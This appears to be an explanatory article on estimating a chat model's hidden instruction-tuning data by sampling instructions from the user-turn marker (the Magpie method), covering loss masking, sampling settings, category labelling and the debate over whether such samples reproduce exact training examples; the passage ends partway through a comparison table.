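# Estimating a Model's Instruction-Tuning Data from Its Own Outputs, and How This Differs from Extracting Training Data

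## Instruction tuning, chat templates and the data that developers do not publish

Developers turn a language model into a chat model, which answers people's messages, by training it on a large collection of instructions and good responses. They usually keep this collection private. In the mid-2020s, researchers began to estimate what such collections contain from the models' own outputs. They give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generates an instruction of the kind a user might type. They gather many of these instructions, sort them by task and treat the result as an estimate of the hidden data. Some researchers think this method shows only what kinds of instructions the developer used, while others report that many of the outputs repeat real training examples exactly or almost exactly.

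### How developers train a chat model

Training starts with pretraining. A developer gathers a large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) classes this as self-supervised learning, because the correct next token is already in the text and nobody has to label it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write a second question.

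Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues a model's training on pairs of instructions and responses. For example, the instruction "Put this sentence in the past tense: The committee meets on Tuesday" is paired with the response "The committee met on Tuesday", and training raises the probability of the response given the instruction. The pairs come from several kinds of sources. For the Tülu 3 models, whose recipe is public, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) combined questions from volunteers, expert annotators and real chatbot users. They filled the gaps with synthetic problems by giving GPT-4o a short description of an imaginary person and asking for a problem to fit, such as a maths problem. They used about 250,000 such descriptions.

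In preference tuning, the developer collects several responses to one instruction, decides which is best, and trains the model towards that one and away from a worse one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the developers of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, drew responses from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o rate them. They used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked one of the others as the rejected one.

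In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a maths problem, the score can be one point if the final answer matches the reference answer and zero otherwise. The data for this stage therefore contain questions and final answers but no worked responses for the model to imitate.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining, and papers in this area call a post-trained model an aligned model. The boundary between the two stages has become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into a late phase of base-model training to prepare the model for post-training. The OLMo 2 developers did something similar with FLAN, a collection of classic language tasks written as instructions, which made up 16.6 percent of the data mix in the last phase of base training for their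 7B (seven-billion-parameter) model. FLAN also supplies 89,982 prompts to Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data, which the OLMo 2 developers used as the basis for their own. A model may therefore be trained on the same kind of instruction, and possibly the same instruction, well before instruction tuning starts.

### The chat template and loss masking

A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, and the chat template marks who is speaking. The template is a fixed arrangement of special tokens around each message, which the developer reserves for this purpose. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the question "What material should I use to build a nest?" and the template of Llama 3, Meta's family of downloadable models. A user marker comes before the question and consists of a token that opens a header, the word "user", and a token that closes the header.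 After the question come an end marker, which is a single token that closes the turn, and an assistant marker, which has the same form as the user marker but contains the word "assistant". The model's reply begins after the assistant marker. The paper calls the part before the question the pre-query template and the part between the question and the reply the post-query template.

Other developers use other tokens in the same roles, and a template can even consist of ordinary words. The estimation method depends on when the model first sees the template. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that developers introduce the special tokens only in post-training, so a model has seen them only alongside post-training data.

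At each position in a chat, in the user's message as well as in the reply, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Chat software normally does not use the predictions for the user's message, because a person has already typed it, and samples tokens only after the assistant marker. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can end the input right after the user marker and let the model continue from there. Customers of a closed service normally cannot, because the company's software wraps their text in the template.

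Training treats the two speakers differently. It works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the training text. With a switch m for each token, the loss on a conversation is

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where tⱼ is the j-th token and p is the probability that the model gave it in view of the tokens before it. In pretraining every mⱼ equals 1. In instruction tuning most developers set mⱼ to 1 for tokens of the response and to 0 for tokens of the instruction, and this is loss masking. In the example above, "The committee met on Tuesday" counts towards the loss and the request to change the tense does not. The model still reads the request, because the prediction of the response depends on it, but no term in the loss measures how well the model predicted the request itself. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of open instruction data,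 gives this rule for longer conversations too: only tokens between an assistant marker and the next user marker count.

Masking is conventional but optional. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the instruction as well, leaving out only the template's fixed tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt tokens and response tokens separate, adjustable weights, which are 0 and 1 respectively in ordinary masking. A developer who publishes no recipe may have used any of these settings.

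### Why the data are usually secret

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its developer may not have published its training data. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of 20 November 2024, post-training data had not been released for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by users' votes.

Companies have not obviously become more open since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies, but Meta, which appears in both years, lost 29 points. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30. IBM scored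 95, so a company can disclose far more than these three do.

Companies seldom explain why they do not publish these data, and researchers' explanations are partly guesswork. Barbero and colleagues point to commercial value, since good post-training data are slow and expensive to collect and may be what sets one model apart from its rivals. Legal exposure is another likely reason, because a developer with data of doubtful origin has little to gain from listing them. Lambert and colleagues left out ShareGPT, a popular set of chatbot conversations, because the users who had shared them online never agreed to their use in training. Wan and colleagues mention the copyright suits against developers, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the privacy risk of training on customers' conversations.

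This secrecy is a practical problem for anyone who adapts an open-weight model. Further training on medical questions, for example, tends to erode the model's general abilities. A common remedy, rehearsal, mixes in data of the kind used in the original training, and it works best when the mix resembles what the model first learned from. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) turned to reconstructing the original data because the developers of mainstream models do not release it.

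### Models whose data are public

Nobody outside a company can check an estimate of a dataset it keeps secret. Researchers who need to know what a model was trained on therefore rely heavily on a small group of open-data models, whose developers publish the training data along with the parameters. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin and Apertus alongside their own Olmo series. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a given text was in a training set, uses OLMo 2's published data from each training stage as its answer key. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies what post-training changes inside a model, and includes OLMo and Apertus models because their training data are known.

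OLMo 2 is the main test case for instruction data. Its 7B and 13B versions share an instruction-tuning set of 939,104 prompts. Barbero and colleagues give 939,344, which is the size of the Tülu 3 set. The difference of 240 equals the number of hard-coded prompts in Tülu 3, so the OLMo 2 set may be the Tülu 3 set without them. Both versions then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The newer Olmo 3 has a larger set, 2.1 million examples according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), with 227,579 of them on using software tools.

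*Open-Reasoner-Zero* serves the same purpose for reinforcement learning. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, without instruction tuning them first. They used about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning questions, which they released, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their template is a short, plainly worded paragraph about a user who asks and an assistant who thinks before answering.

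A researcher can search every stage of OLMo 2's training data for a sentence that the model produces, but only the last stage of Open-Reasoner-Zero's training data is public. Alibaba has not released the pretraining data of Qwen2.5, its base model. Many of the questions in the last stage come from competitions and collections that had long been on the web, so if the model writes one out, it may have learned it in either stage. Ettinger and colleagues raise a related worry that, when reinforcement learning starts from such base models, test questions may already be in the unreleased earlier data. Both cases are also limited because their developers drew heavily on public datasets, which a company's private collection may not resemble.

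### Examples, distribution and shares

"Recovering the training data" can mean several things. Suppose a developer tunes a model on just ten pairs.

| Category | Pairs | One of the instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 5 | A train covers 120 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed? | 50% |
| Coding | 3 | Write a Python function that reverses a list. | 30% |
| Letters | 2 | Write a polite letter declining a wedding invitation. | 20% |

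The individual examples are the ten texts themselves. Recovering one means producing, for instance, the train question with the figures 120 km and 2 hours.

The distribution is the source from which the developer drew the ten texts, together with the probability of each text it could produce. Suppose all five maths questions came from one pattern, in which a vehicle covers some distance in some time. Someone who knows the pattern can write "A bus covers 180 km in 3 hours. What is its average speed?" This question is as typical as any of the five, though the developer never used it. Because there are so few round numbers to choose from, the same person might also reproduce the question about the train and its 120 km by chance, without having seen it.

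The category shares, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, form the training mixture, written α. They contain no instructions, and they depend on how someone defines the categories. For example, a request for a program that computes average speeds could go under maths or coding.

A researcher can succeed at one of these targets without succeeding at the others. Someone who recovered only the three coding instructions, word for word, would have 30 percent of the dataset but would estimate the share of coding at 100 percent. Another researcher might estimate all three shares exactly from outputs that include none of the original instructions.

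Developers' disclosures differ in the same way. Lambert and colleagues published all of Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data, so anyone can calculate its composition. Mathematics makes up 35.6 percent of the prompts, coding 15.1, general conversation 12.4, safety 11.8, knowledge recall 11.2, languages other than English 10.6, and instructions with exact formal constraints 3.2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives shares without the examples, so outsiders cannot inspect the texts. Meta's instruction-tuning data were 52.66 percent general English, 21.19 percent reasoning and tool use, and 14.89 percent code, with smaller categories making up the rest.

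### The disagreement

Ding and Wang sampled 100,000 instructions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and describe them as an approximation of the original distribution. In a declaration at the end of their paper, they call the method "unable to extract exact training data" and conclude that it raises no concern about copying proprietary data. They did not test this, and could hardly have done so, because Meta's instruction data are private.

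Barbero and colleagues gave the same kind of prompt to OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose published training data they could compare with the outputs. They report that models "readily regurgitate training data" from both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They expected the outputs to come from the same distribution as the training set, but found them closer to the training set than that alone would explain. Their count, however, includes outputs that match a training example in meaning but differ in some words or numbers, which would not count as "exact training data", the phrase Ding and Wang use. The two papers therefore differ partly over what to call extraction. They also differ over whether a model's outputs are closer to its training examples than fresh examples from the same source would be, which public data can help to settle.

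## How instructions are sampled, and why the model can write them

Xu and colleagues devised Magpie, the usual method for collecting instructions from a chat model, to get a cheap source of training data. It needs no example questions and no prompt asking for instructions. Ding and Wang later used the same sampling step to estimate what data a model had already been trained on.

### The procedure

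1. Give the model the user marker and nothing after it.
2. Sample one token at a time until the model produces the end marker, and save the text as one instruction.
3. Clear the input and return to step 1, until there are N instructions.
4. Put each instruction into the full template, ending with the assistant marker, and let the model write a response.

Estimating the hidden data uses only steps 1 to 3, while step 4 matters to someone who wants to train another model on the pairs.

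Write T for the user marker and x for an instruction of n tokens, the last of which is the end marker. The probability that one pass produces x is

p(x | T) = p(x₁ | T) · p(x₂ | T, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | T, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each pass is an independent draw from this distribution, so an instruction with a probability of one in a thousand should turn up about 100 times in 100,000 draws. Adding up p(x | T) over all the instructions in a category gives that category's share of what the model generates, and these shares form the generation mixture π. The method is useful for estimating the training mixture α to the extent that π resembles α. The formula does not guarantee this resemblance, which rests on Ding and Wang's hypothesis that a model's training data shape what it tends to write when the input specifies very little.

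Many of the samples look like things people type. Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced a riddle about three unlabelled light switches, a request for a Python program that adds sales tax to an order, and a request for birthday ideas for a partner. Others are odd, such as a description of a cup of coffee cooling in a restaurant, followed by a question about whether the reader has noticed that coffee has two colours. Another gives salary figures for 13 new employees and ends before any question or request.

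Sampling instructions is fast and cheap. On a server with four A100 graphics processors, Xu and colleagues drew 3 million instructions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 1.55 hours and 1 million from the 70B model in 3.5 hours. The responses took 50 and 150 hours, presumably because they are much longer. At cloud prices, instructions and responses together cost about $0.12 per thousand pairs for the smaller model and $1.10 for the larger, or roughly $360 and $1,100 in total. If cost is proportional to time, the instructions alone cost about $11 and $25. At the 70B model's speed, sampling the 100,000 instructions that Ding and Wang used would take about 21 minutes. A researcher can therefore repeat the sampling with other starting texts and settings to see how much the shares change.

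### What the starting text selects

A model continues whatever text it receives, so the choice of starting text decides which distribution the samples come from.

| Starting text | What the model continues | Value for estimating the original mix |
|---|---|---|
| Begin-of-text token alone | Anything that can open a document, such as an article, a program or a chat | Poor, because instructions come mixed with other text |
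| A neutral phrase without the template, such as "Here is a question:" | Whatever tends to follow that phrase, in any kind of source | Doubtful, because the phrase itself favours some tasks |
| User marker | Whatever tends to open a user's turn | The standard choice |
| System prompt naming a domain, then the user marker | A user's turn in a chat about that domain | None for shares across domains |

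Barbero and colleagues compared the begin token with the user marker on OLMo 2 13B. They generated 1,000 texts from each start and found the most similar item in the model's instruction-tuning set for each text. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts close in meaning score near 1. The mean score was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 with the begin token alone. Both scores are high partly because each text is scored against its best match among about 939,000 items. The gap of 0.035 is modest, but with 1,000 texts on each side it is unlikely to be due to chance. OLMo 2's begin token also opens every chat in its template, so a text generated from that token alone can be a chat but need not be.

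This comparison leaves open whether the special tokens matter, or whether any hint that a question is coming would work as well. Testing a neutral phrase would help settle this, but Barbero and colleagues did not try one on OLMo 2. Their work on Open-Reasoner-Zero comes closer to such a test, because that model's template consists mostly of ordinary words and ends with "This is the problem:". Given this template, the model very consistently wrote a question, then its reasoning, then an answer, so ordinary words can work. But those words also indicate that a problem comes next, so a base model would probably write one too. The output may therefore depend as much on the template's meaning as on the training that used it.

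Examples in the starting text steer the output even more. Self-Instruct, an older method, gives a model seed instructions and has it write more. Xu and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the new instructions mostly followed the seeds' patterns. Instructions made this way therefore reflect the taste of whoever picked the seeds.

Naming a domain in the system prompt, the message that sets out the model's role before the user's turn, has a similar effect. For maths, Xu and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing a maths tutor whose users will ask "a wide range of complex mathematical questions". They then added the user marker and sampled as before. The samples now come from p(x | s, T), where s is the system prompt, and nearly all of them should be maths. Maths made up 50 percent of the ten-pair dataset from the previous section, but a maths prompt would push its estimated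 share towards 100 percent. A coding prompt would do the same for coding, so the estimates would reflect the researcher's choice of prompt. Such samples can still show what kind of maths instructions a model tends to produce, and they are a practical way to generate more of them. Xu and colleagues used domain prompts to build a supplement of 150,000 maths, coding and reasoning instructions.

Even a bland system prompt changes the samples. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 the default prompt of Vicuna, another chat model, which merely describes a curious user talking to a helpful assistant. The instructions Llama 3 wrote became easier and, in general, worse. The paper recommends leaving the system prompt out, which suits Llama 3 because, according to the paper, it has no official one. But if a developer began every training conversation with the same system message, leaving it out would make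 sampling less like training.

The user marker can also follow a complete exchange, in which case the model writes a follow-up question. The 8B model sometimes failed to write as the user, so Xu and colleagues added a system prompt to keep it in that role. The same problem can occur in a first turn. One text that Barbero and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct using only the user marker starts "Okay, so I need to figure out" and works through an infinite nested square root, which reads like a model's own reasoning. Anyone estimating category shares has to decide whether to count it as a maths instruction or discard it.

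### Sampling settings, duplicates and filters

Temperature and top-p control how software picks a token from the model's probabilities. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours likely tokens, and a higher one makes unlikely tokens more probable. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest.

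Both settings can shift category shares. Suppose the first token settles the category, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to maths, 0.3 to coding and 0.2 to letters. At temperature 1.25 the shares become 46.6, 31.0 and 22.4 percent. At temperature 0.5 they are 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 percent. If the software always takes the most probable token, every sample is the same maths question. The category of a real instruction becomes clear over several tokens, so it is hard to predict how much each category will gain or lose.

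The software applies top-p at every token, so the effect of even a 0.99 setting accumulates over an instruction. If the dropped tokens held a full 1 percent of the probability each time, about 40 percent of 50-token instructions sampled without the cutoff would contain at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The true figure is lower because the model is often nearly certain of the next token. Instructions in rare languages or with unusual openings are the most likely to be excluded, because their first tokens may be among those dropped.

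Sampling draws from p(x | T) itself only when temperature and top-p are both 1. Barbero and colleagues left the temperature at 1. Xu and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 to 1.2 and top-p values from 0.99 to 1, and found that higher values lowered quality slightly, made the instructions harder and greatly increased their variety. They therefore used a range of settings, with temperatures up to 1.25. Only 300,000 of the 3 million instructions from the 8B model, and 300,000 of the 1 million from the 70B model, were sampled with both values at 1. The range was sensible for a training set, but those two subsets are better evidence of Llama 3's original mix than the full collections.

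Duplicates should also be treated differently in the two uses. Xu and colleagues use an embedding model again to compute each instruction's distance to its nearest neighbour, and their filters drop instructions whose distance is zero. A repeated instruction is mostly redundant for training, but the repetition gives information about π when estimating it. If five of ten samples are maths questions and three of those five are identical, dropping two copies lowers the share of maths from 50 to 37.5 percent. The count of what the model generates should include duplicates, whether they come from text that the developer included many times or the instruction is just very predictable.

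Quality filters distort an estimate the most. Xu and colleagues offer eight measures to filter on: instruction length, response length, task category, quality, difficulty, distance to the nearest neighbour, and two scores for the response from a model that rates answers. Their filter for the 8B model's data keeps instructions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated as at least good in quality and at least medium in difficulty, then takes the 300,000 with the longest responses. A request for a complete program has a good chance of passing this filter and a short factual question has very little, so the filtered set is no longer a sample of what the model tends to write.

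Taking a random subset doesn't change the expected shares. Neither do the settings for step 4, unless a later filter uses the responses. Xu and colleagues always chose the most probable token in step 4, on the intuition that such tokens are more likely to come from the model's training data.

### Why can the model write instructions at all?

Loss masking excludes the user's words from the training targets, but in step 2 the model generates such words itself. Xu and colleagues say that Magpie produces good instructions even from models whose developers masked the instruction loss. They suggest "implicit memorization of instruction distributions" as an explanation and leave the question to future research.

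Some models may be able to write instructions because their developers did not mask the instructions from the loss during fine-tuning. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that several open post-training frameworks, including the popular Hugging Face TRL, compute the loss on users' queries by default. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) notes that some commercial services let customers give prompt tokens a fraction of the normal weight in the loss. OpenAI offered this setting but later removed it. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) describes a project that tried training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without loss on the prompts. The average score was 39.4 with it and 38.7 without, so the project kept the loss on prompts.

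If a developer did mask the instructions, the model could still have learned to write them in at least four ways. All of them may have contributed in a given model.

The model may have been trained on instructions before instruction tuning. Base training doesn't mask any tokens, so OLMo 2 could reproduce a FLAN question from that stage word for word even if masking during instruction tuning had worked perfectly. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was much more likely to reproduce an instruction-tuning example if its earlier training data also contained similar examples.

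The model may also have learned to write instructions from ordinary web text, which contains forum questions, interviews, homework and, increasingly, conversations with chatbots. A model trained on enough of this text can produce roughly the kinds of requests people make of an assistant. The marker then only has to indicate that a user's message comes next, and in Llama 3's template it contains the word "user". If web text were the only source, the samples would reflect how the web represents users' requests, and the developer's own dataset would have little influence on them.

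The model may also work backwards from the responses. It is easy to guess what someone asked from a response like "To find the average speed of the train, divide the distance by the time." Masked training raises the probability of thousands of such responses. The model may learn from them which subjects come up in chats, and write fitting questions that no developer used.

Finally, the model may remember particular prompts. Masking takes the prompt's own term out of the loss, but it does not freeze the prompt's probability, because the same parameters produce the predictions for both speakers. Barbero and colleagues show with a short derivation how a masked prompt could become more likely. Let Q be the question, A the answer, θ the parameters and η the size of the training step. One step of masked training gives

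θ′ = θ + η ∇ log P(A | Q; θ)

where ∇ stands for the direction in which changing the parameters raises the quantity most steeply. To a first approximation, the question's log-probability after the step is

log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η [∇ log P(A | Q; θ)] · [∇ log P(Q; θ)]

Training on the answer also makes the question more likely if the dot product of the two directions is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Barbero and colleagues call this mathematical speculation and don't measure the dot product. The mechanism is also as consistent with general learning as with memory, because a step that makes the question about the train more likely may do the same for every other question about average speed.

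### Experiments on masked prompts

The most direct test is in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* by Furukawa and Oprea (2026), a paper mainly about an attack. They further trained two instruction-tuned models on 5,040 examples from either OpenMathInstruct, a maths dataset, or AceReason, a maths and coding dataset. They did this once with loss on all tokens and once with loss on the responses only. Then they requested questions on about 400 topics, averaging 100 attempts per topic, and counted how many training questions the models reproduced almost word for word.

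| Model and dataset | Before the extra training | After training, prompts masked | After training, loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.19% | 1.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 0.93% | 2.31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 0.61% | 1.19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 0.61% | 1.90% |

In all four cases, masking reduced recovery but left it above the starting level, with about 30 to 50 percent of the increase remaining. Matches in meaning followed the same pattern. For Llama on AceReason, they rose from zero to 1.88 percent with masking and 3.79 percent without. So training on responses alone still makes the questions a model writes more similar to the prompts it saw.

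The numbers are small, though, since 0.61 percent of 5,040 questions is about 31. On AceReason, a score for shared word sequences barely changed under masking, and one version of it fell for Llama, from 13.8 to 12.0. A model that has learned a dataset's style from its responses will also reproduce some real questions by chance, particularly in school maths, where many questions are alike. Furukawa and Oprea did not compare the results with those for unused questions from the same datasets, which could have separated chance from memorization. They also used an ordinary request, "Please provide a question about" a topic, so the model wrote its questions in the assistant's turn, where its training had taken place. Prompting with the user marker might give different results.

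Results on personal data are similar, with more exceptions. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on German hospital reports in which patients' and doctors' names appeared in the input but not in the text the model had to produce. After training, a small Llama model gave the names a higher probability than before. To extract names, the researchers supplied the 50 tokens before each name and the name's first letter. Correct completions rose from 25 to 91 for Llama 3.2 1B, but the number of different names stayed at 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. How often a name occurred in the training data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often it was extracted. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more.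 If that also holds for instructions, a model retains a masked prompt mainly where its content helps to predict the response.

Even then, the trace may omit the details. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in training examples for an email-rewriting task. The target response always contained the code. When the input contained it too, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the input, even after many repetitions. When the code was hidden from the input during training, later recall could become reliable. The study concerns secrets in the response, so it does not test masked prompts directly, but it bears on the idea that models learn questions from answers that restate them. A model can predict "120 km" in a response by copying it from the prompt, so training on that response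 does little to make the model store the figure. The general subject and form of a question may well survive masking better than its exact numbers.

Theory suggests that masking does leave a gap in what diffusion language models learn. These models fill in blanks in a text, in any order, so in principle they could reconstruct a prompt from its response. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that tuning on responses alone never trains them to do this, because the prompt is always complete during that stage.

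Barbero and colleagues measured higher similarity with the user marker than with a bare begin token (0.892 against 0.857). This suggests that OLMo 2 associates the marker with the kind of text in its instruction-tuning set, and they read it that way because developers introduce the template only in post-training. But a model that had learned about users' questions only from the web would also write more questions after a user marker than after a bare begin token, which would make its outputs more similar to a set full of questions. The gap is therefore compatible with all four explanations. Giving the same marker to OLMo 2's base model would be a useful control.

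Their measurement on reinforcement learning is more informative because it compares a model before and after one stage of training. They computed the probability of each training question under the Qwen2.5 7B base model and under Open-Reasoner-Zero, which Hu and colleagues trained from it. Many questions became more likely, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A question with a probability of 10⁻⁵ should appear about once in 100,000 samples, the number Barbero and colleagues drew from Open-Reasoner-Zero, while one at 10⁻¹¹ would practically never appear.

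Pretraining cannot explain this rise, since both models share it, and reinforcement learning does not train the model to predict the question. Learning to answer the questions somehow made them more likely, which supports learning backwards from responses, memory of the prompts, or both. The model's solutions may contribute, since in one published example the reasoning begins by restating the whole problem, and training rewards such text when the answer is right. However, the codes in the email experiment suggest that restating visible text is a weak way to memorise it. A simpler possibility is that practice on maths made all questions of this type more likely, including ones the model never saw. Barbero and colleagues report no comparison with unseen questions, and they do not know what causes the rise.

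The evidence so far suggests that base training supplies most of the ability to write a plausible instruction, post-training changes which instructions the model prefers, and memory of individual masked prompts adds a smaller amount that is hard to measure. For a cleaner test, researchers could write new instructions that have never been online, tune one copy of a base model on half of them with masking and another copy on the same half without it, and sample from both starting at the user marker. If the samples were closer to the half used in training than to the unused half, the difference would be due to memory. None of the experiments above combines these elements.

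### Why the method needs an open-weight model

Step 1 requires control over the exact tokens that reach the model. A closed chat service wraps each customer's message in the full template, so the model responds to an empty message as it would to any other message. Typing the user marker does not normally help, because a careful service treats it as ordinary text within the customer's message. Barbero and colleagues therefore limit their claims to open models. They add that someone might get a closed model to treat typed text as special tokens, which earlier work suggests may be possible, but they did not try it.

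A customer can always ask a closed model to make up questions, as Furukawa and Oprea did through an interface that returned only text. The model then writes as an assistant carrying out a request. If the request lists topics, that list largely determines the share of questions in each category, as a domain system prompt does. If it lists none, the samples show the questions the model writes on request, which may differ from those it would write in the user's place.

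## Which task categories the samples show

To measure what share of the sampled instructions falls into each category, a researcher must draw up a list of categories and assign each instruction to one. A million instructions are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually does the labelling. The shares therefore depend on the category list and the labelling model as well as on the model that wrote the instructions.

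### How Magpie's labels work

Xu and colleagues sampled the 1 million instructions in Magpie-Pro from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They had the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct label each instruction with twelve possible tags: information seeking, creative writing, advice seeking, planning, maths, reasoning, brainstorming, editing, coding and debugging, role playing, data analysis, and others. The smaller model had to pick exactly one primary tag and could add secondary ones.

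These tags overlap. The labelling prompt describes information seeking as asking for "specific information or facts about various topics", which fits a question on nearly any subject. "What does a hash table do?" asks for information about programming, so a labeller could reasonably choose either tag. Some of the paper's own examples are just as hard to place. The remark about two-coloured coffee is tagged as information seeking, although it hardly asks for information. Another sample tells the reader they are the founder of a financial planning company and asks how they will prepare for a new client. The paper tags it as planning, but it could equally be role playing.

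A different labeller might draw the category boundaries differently. Xu and colleagues had Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model from another family, re-rate the quality and difficulty of the 8B model's instructions, and both ratings were higher. They report no such test for the task categories.

### Mostly requests for information

Over half of the instructions in Magpie-Pro seek information. Creative writing comes next, followed by advice, planning and maths. In the text, Xu and colleagues give only this ranking, but it limits how large each share can be. All the categories other than information seeking must fit into less than 50 percent. Creative writing, advice and planning are each at least as large as maths, so maths must be below 12.5 percent (50 divided by 4). Coding and reasoning rank lower still, so each is below 10 percent. Together, maths, reasoning and coding make up less than 25 percent,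 and they could get close to that only if they were all about as large as creative writing.

The paper also charts the category shares, apparently from largest to smallest, with coding ninth. If so, coding accounts for less than 6.25 percent of Magpie-Pro.

The 3 million instructions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct have largely similar shares of each task category, with less creative writing. This similarity is only weak evidence that Meta tuned both models on much the same instructions, because the models probably also share most of their pretraining data and a Llama 3 model labelled both collections.

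Xu and colleagues also observe that the distribution agrees with what people ask chatbots. This is good in a training set, but it makes the source of the pattern harder to identify, because the model could also have learned users' habits from the web.

Specialised models give a clearer sign that training affects the samples. With the same method, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote a request for a Python function that extracts the domain from each email address in a list, and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct wrote a geometry problem about enlarging a rectangle. The paper prints only one example from each model and does not report how common such tasks were among its samples. These models may also have been trained on a lot of specialised text before instruction tuning, so the examples do not show which stage of training led to them.

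A list can also lack a category that mattered in training. In Tülu 3's public data, safety prompts and prompts in languages other than English each make up more than a tenth. Magpie's list has no tag for either, so instructions of both kinds would end up under other tags. Xu and colleagues measured safety separately with the classifier Llama-Guard-2. It marked about 0.65 percent of Magpie-Pro as unsafe. Two thirds of that was specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, and very little was about crime or violence. If Meta used safety prompts at a rate similar to Tülu 3's, the samples barely reflect them. The comparison is rough, because safety data can include harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the classifier should not flag those.

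### A "significant" or a "small" share of technical tasks

Ding and Wang drew their 100,000 instructions from the same model with the same user marker. They report "a significant proportion of coding, mathematical, and reasoning tasks", which they think reflects the demanding data Meta probably used. Xu and colleagues, however, attribute their trained models' weaker results on reasoning tests to the "small proportion of reasoning instructions" in the Magpie collections.

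The two descriptions could fit the same data, although they sound opposed. Ding and Wang mention "more common information-seeking queries" alongside the technical ones, which agrees with the ranking in Magpie-Pro. That ranking would still hold if technical tasks made up 20 percent of the instructions, and a writer could call 20 percent significant or small depending on the comparison. Ding and Wang were comparing their data with public instruction datasets, many of which, they say, contain too much generic conversation and too little complex reasoning. Xu and colleagues were explaining why their models did badly at maths.

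Chance could not produce much of a difference between the two collections. For a share of about 20 percent, the standard error with 100,000 samples is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percentage points. The size of Meta's hidden dataset does not enter into this calculation, so 100,000 samples are plenty for measuring what the model tends to write. If the shares in the two collections differed by several points, the cause would have to be something the researchers did differently, such as the temperature, a filter, the labeller or the category list.

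Ding and Wang do not state what temperature or top-p they used for the instructions, who or what labelled them, or how they defined the categories. Even two clearly different sets of percentages would therefore be poor evidence that the underlying samples differed, and the wording gives no reason to think they do.

### Comparison with Meta's published shares

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives Meta's own breakdown of its instruction-tuning data, which readers can compare with the estimates from samples. However, it may describe a later release than the model both teams sampled. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as the source for Llama 3.1, while Magpie-Pro comes from Llama 3, and Meta could have changed the mix between the two.

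Meta's 52.66 percent of general English can't be matched with the "over half" of Magpie-Pro that seeks information, because the categories are too different. General English presumably includes requests for stories, advice, plans and edits, which have their own tags in Magpie's list. Technical tasks are easier to compare. The second row of the table adds Meta's share for code to its share for reasoning and tool use.

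| Tasks | Magpie-Pro, limit implied by the ranking | Meta's instruction-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Under 10% | 14.89% |
| Maths, reasoning and coding together | Under 25% | 36.08%, including tool use |

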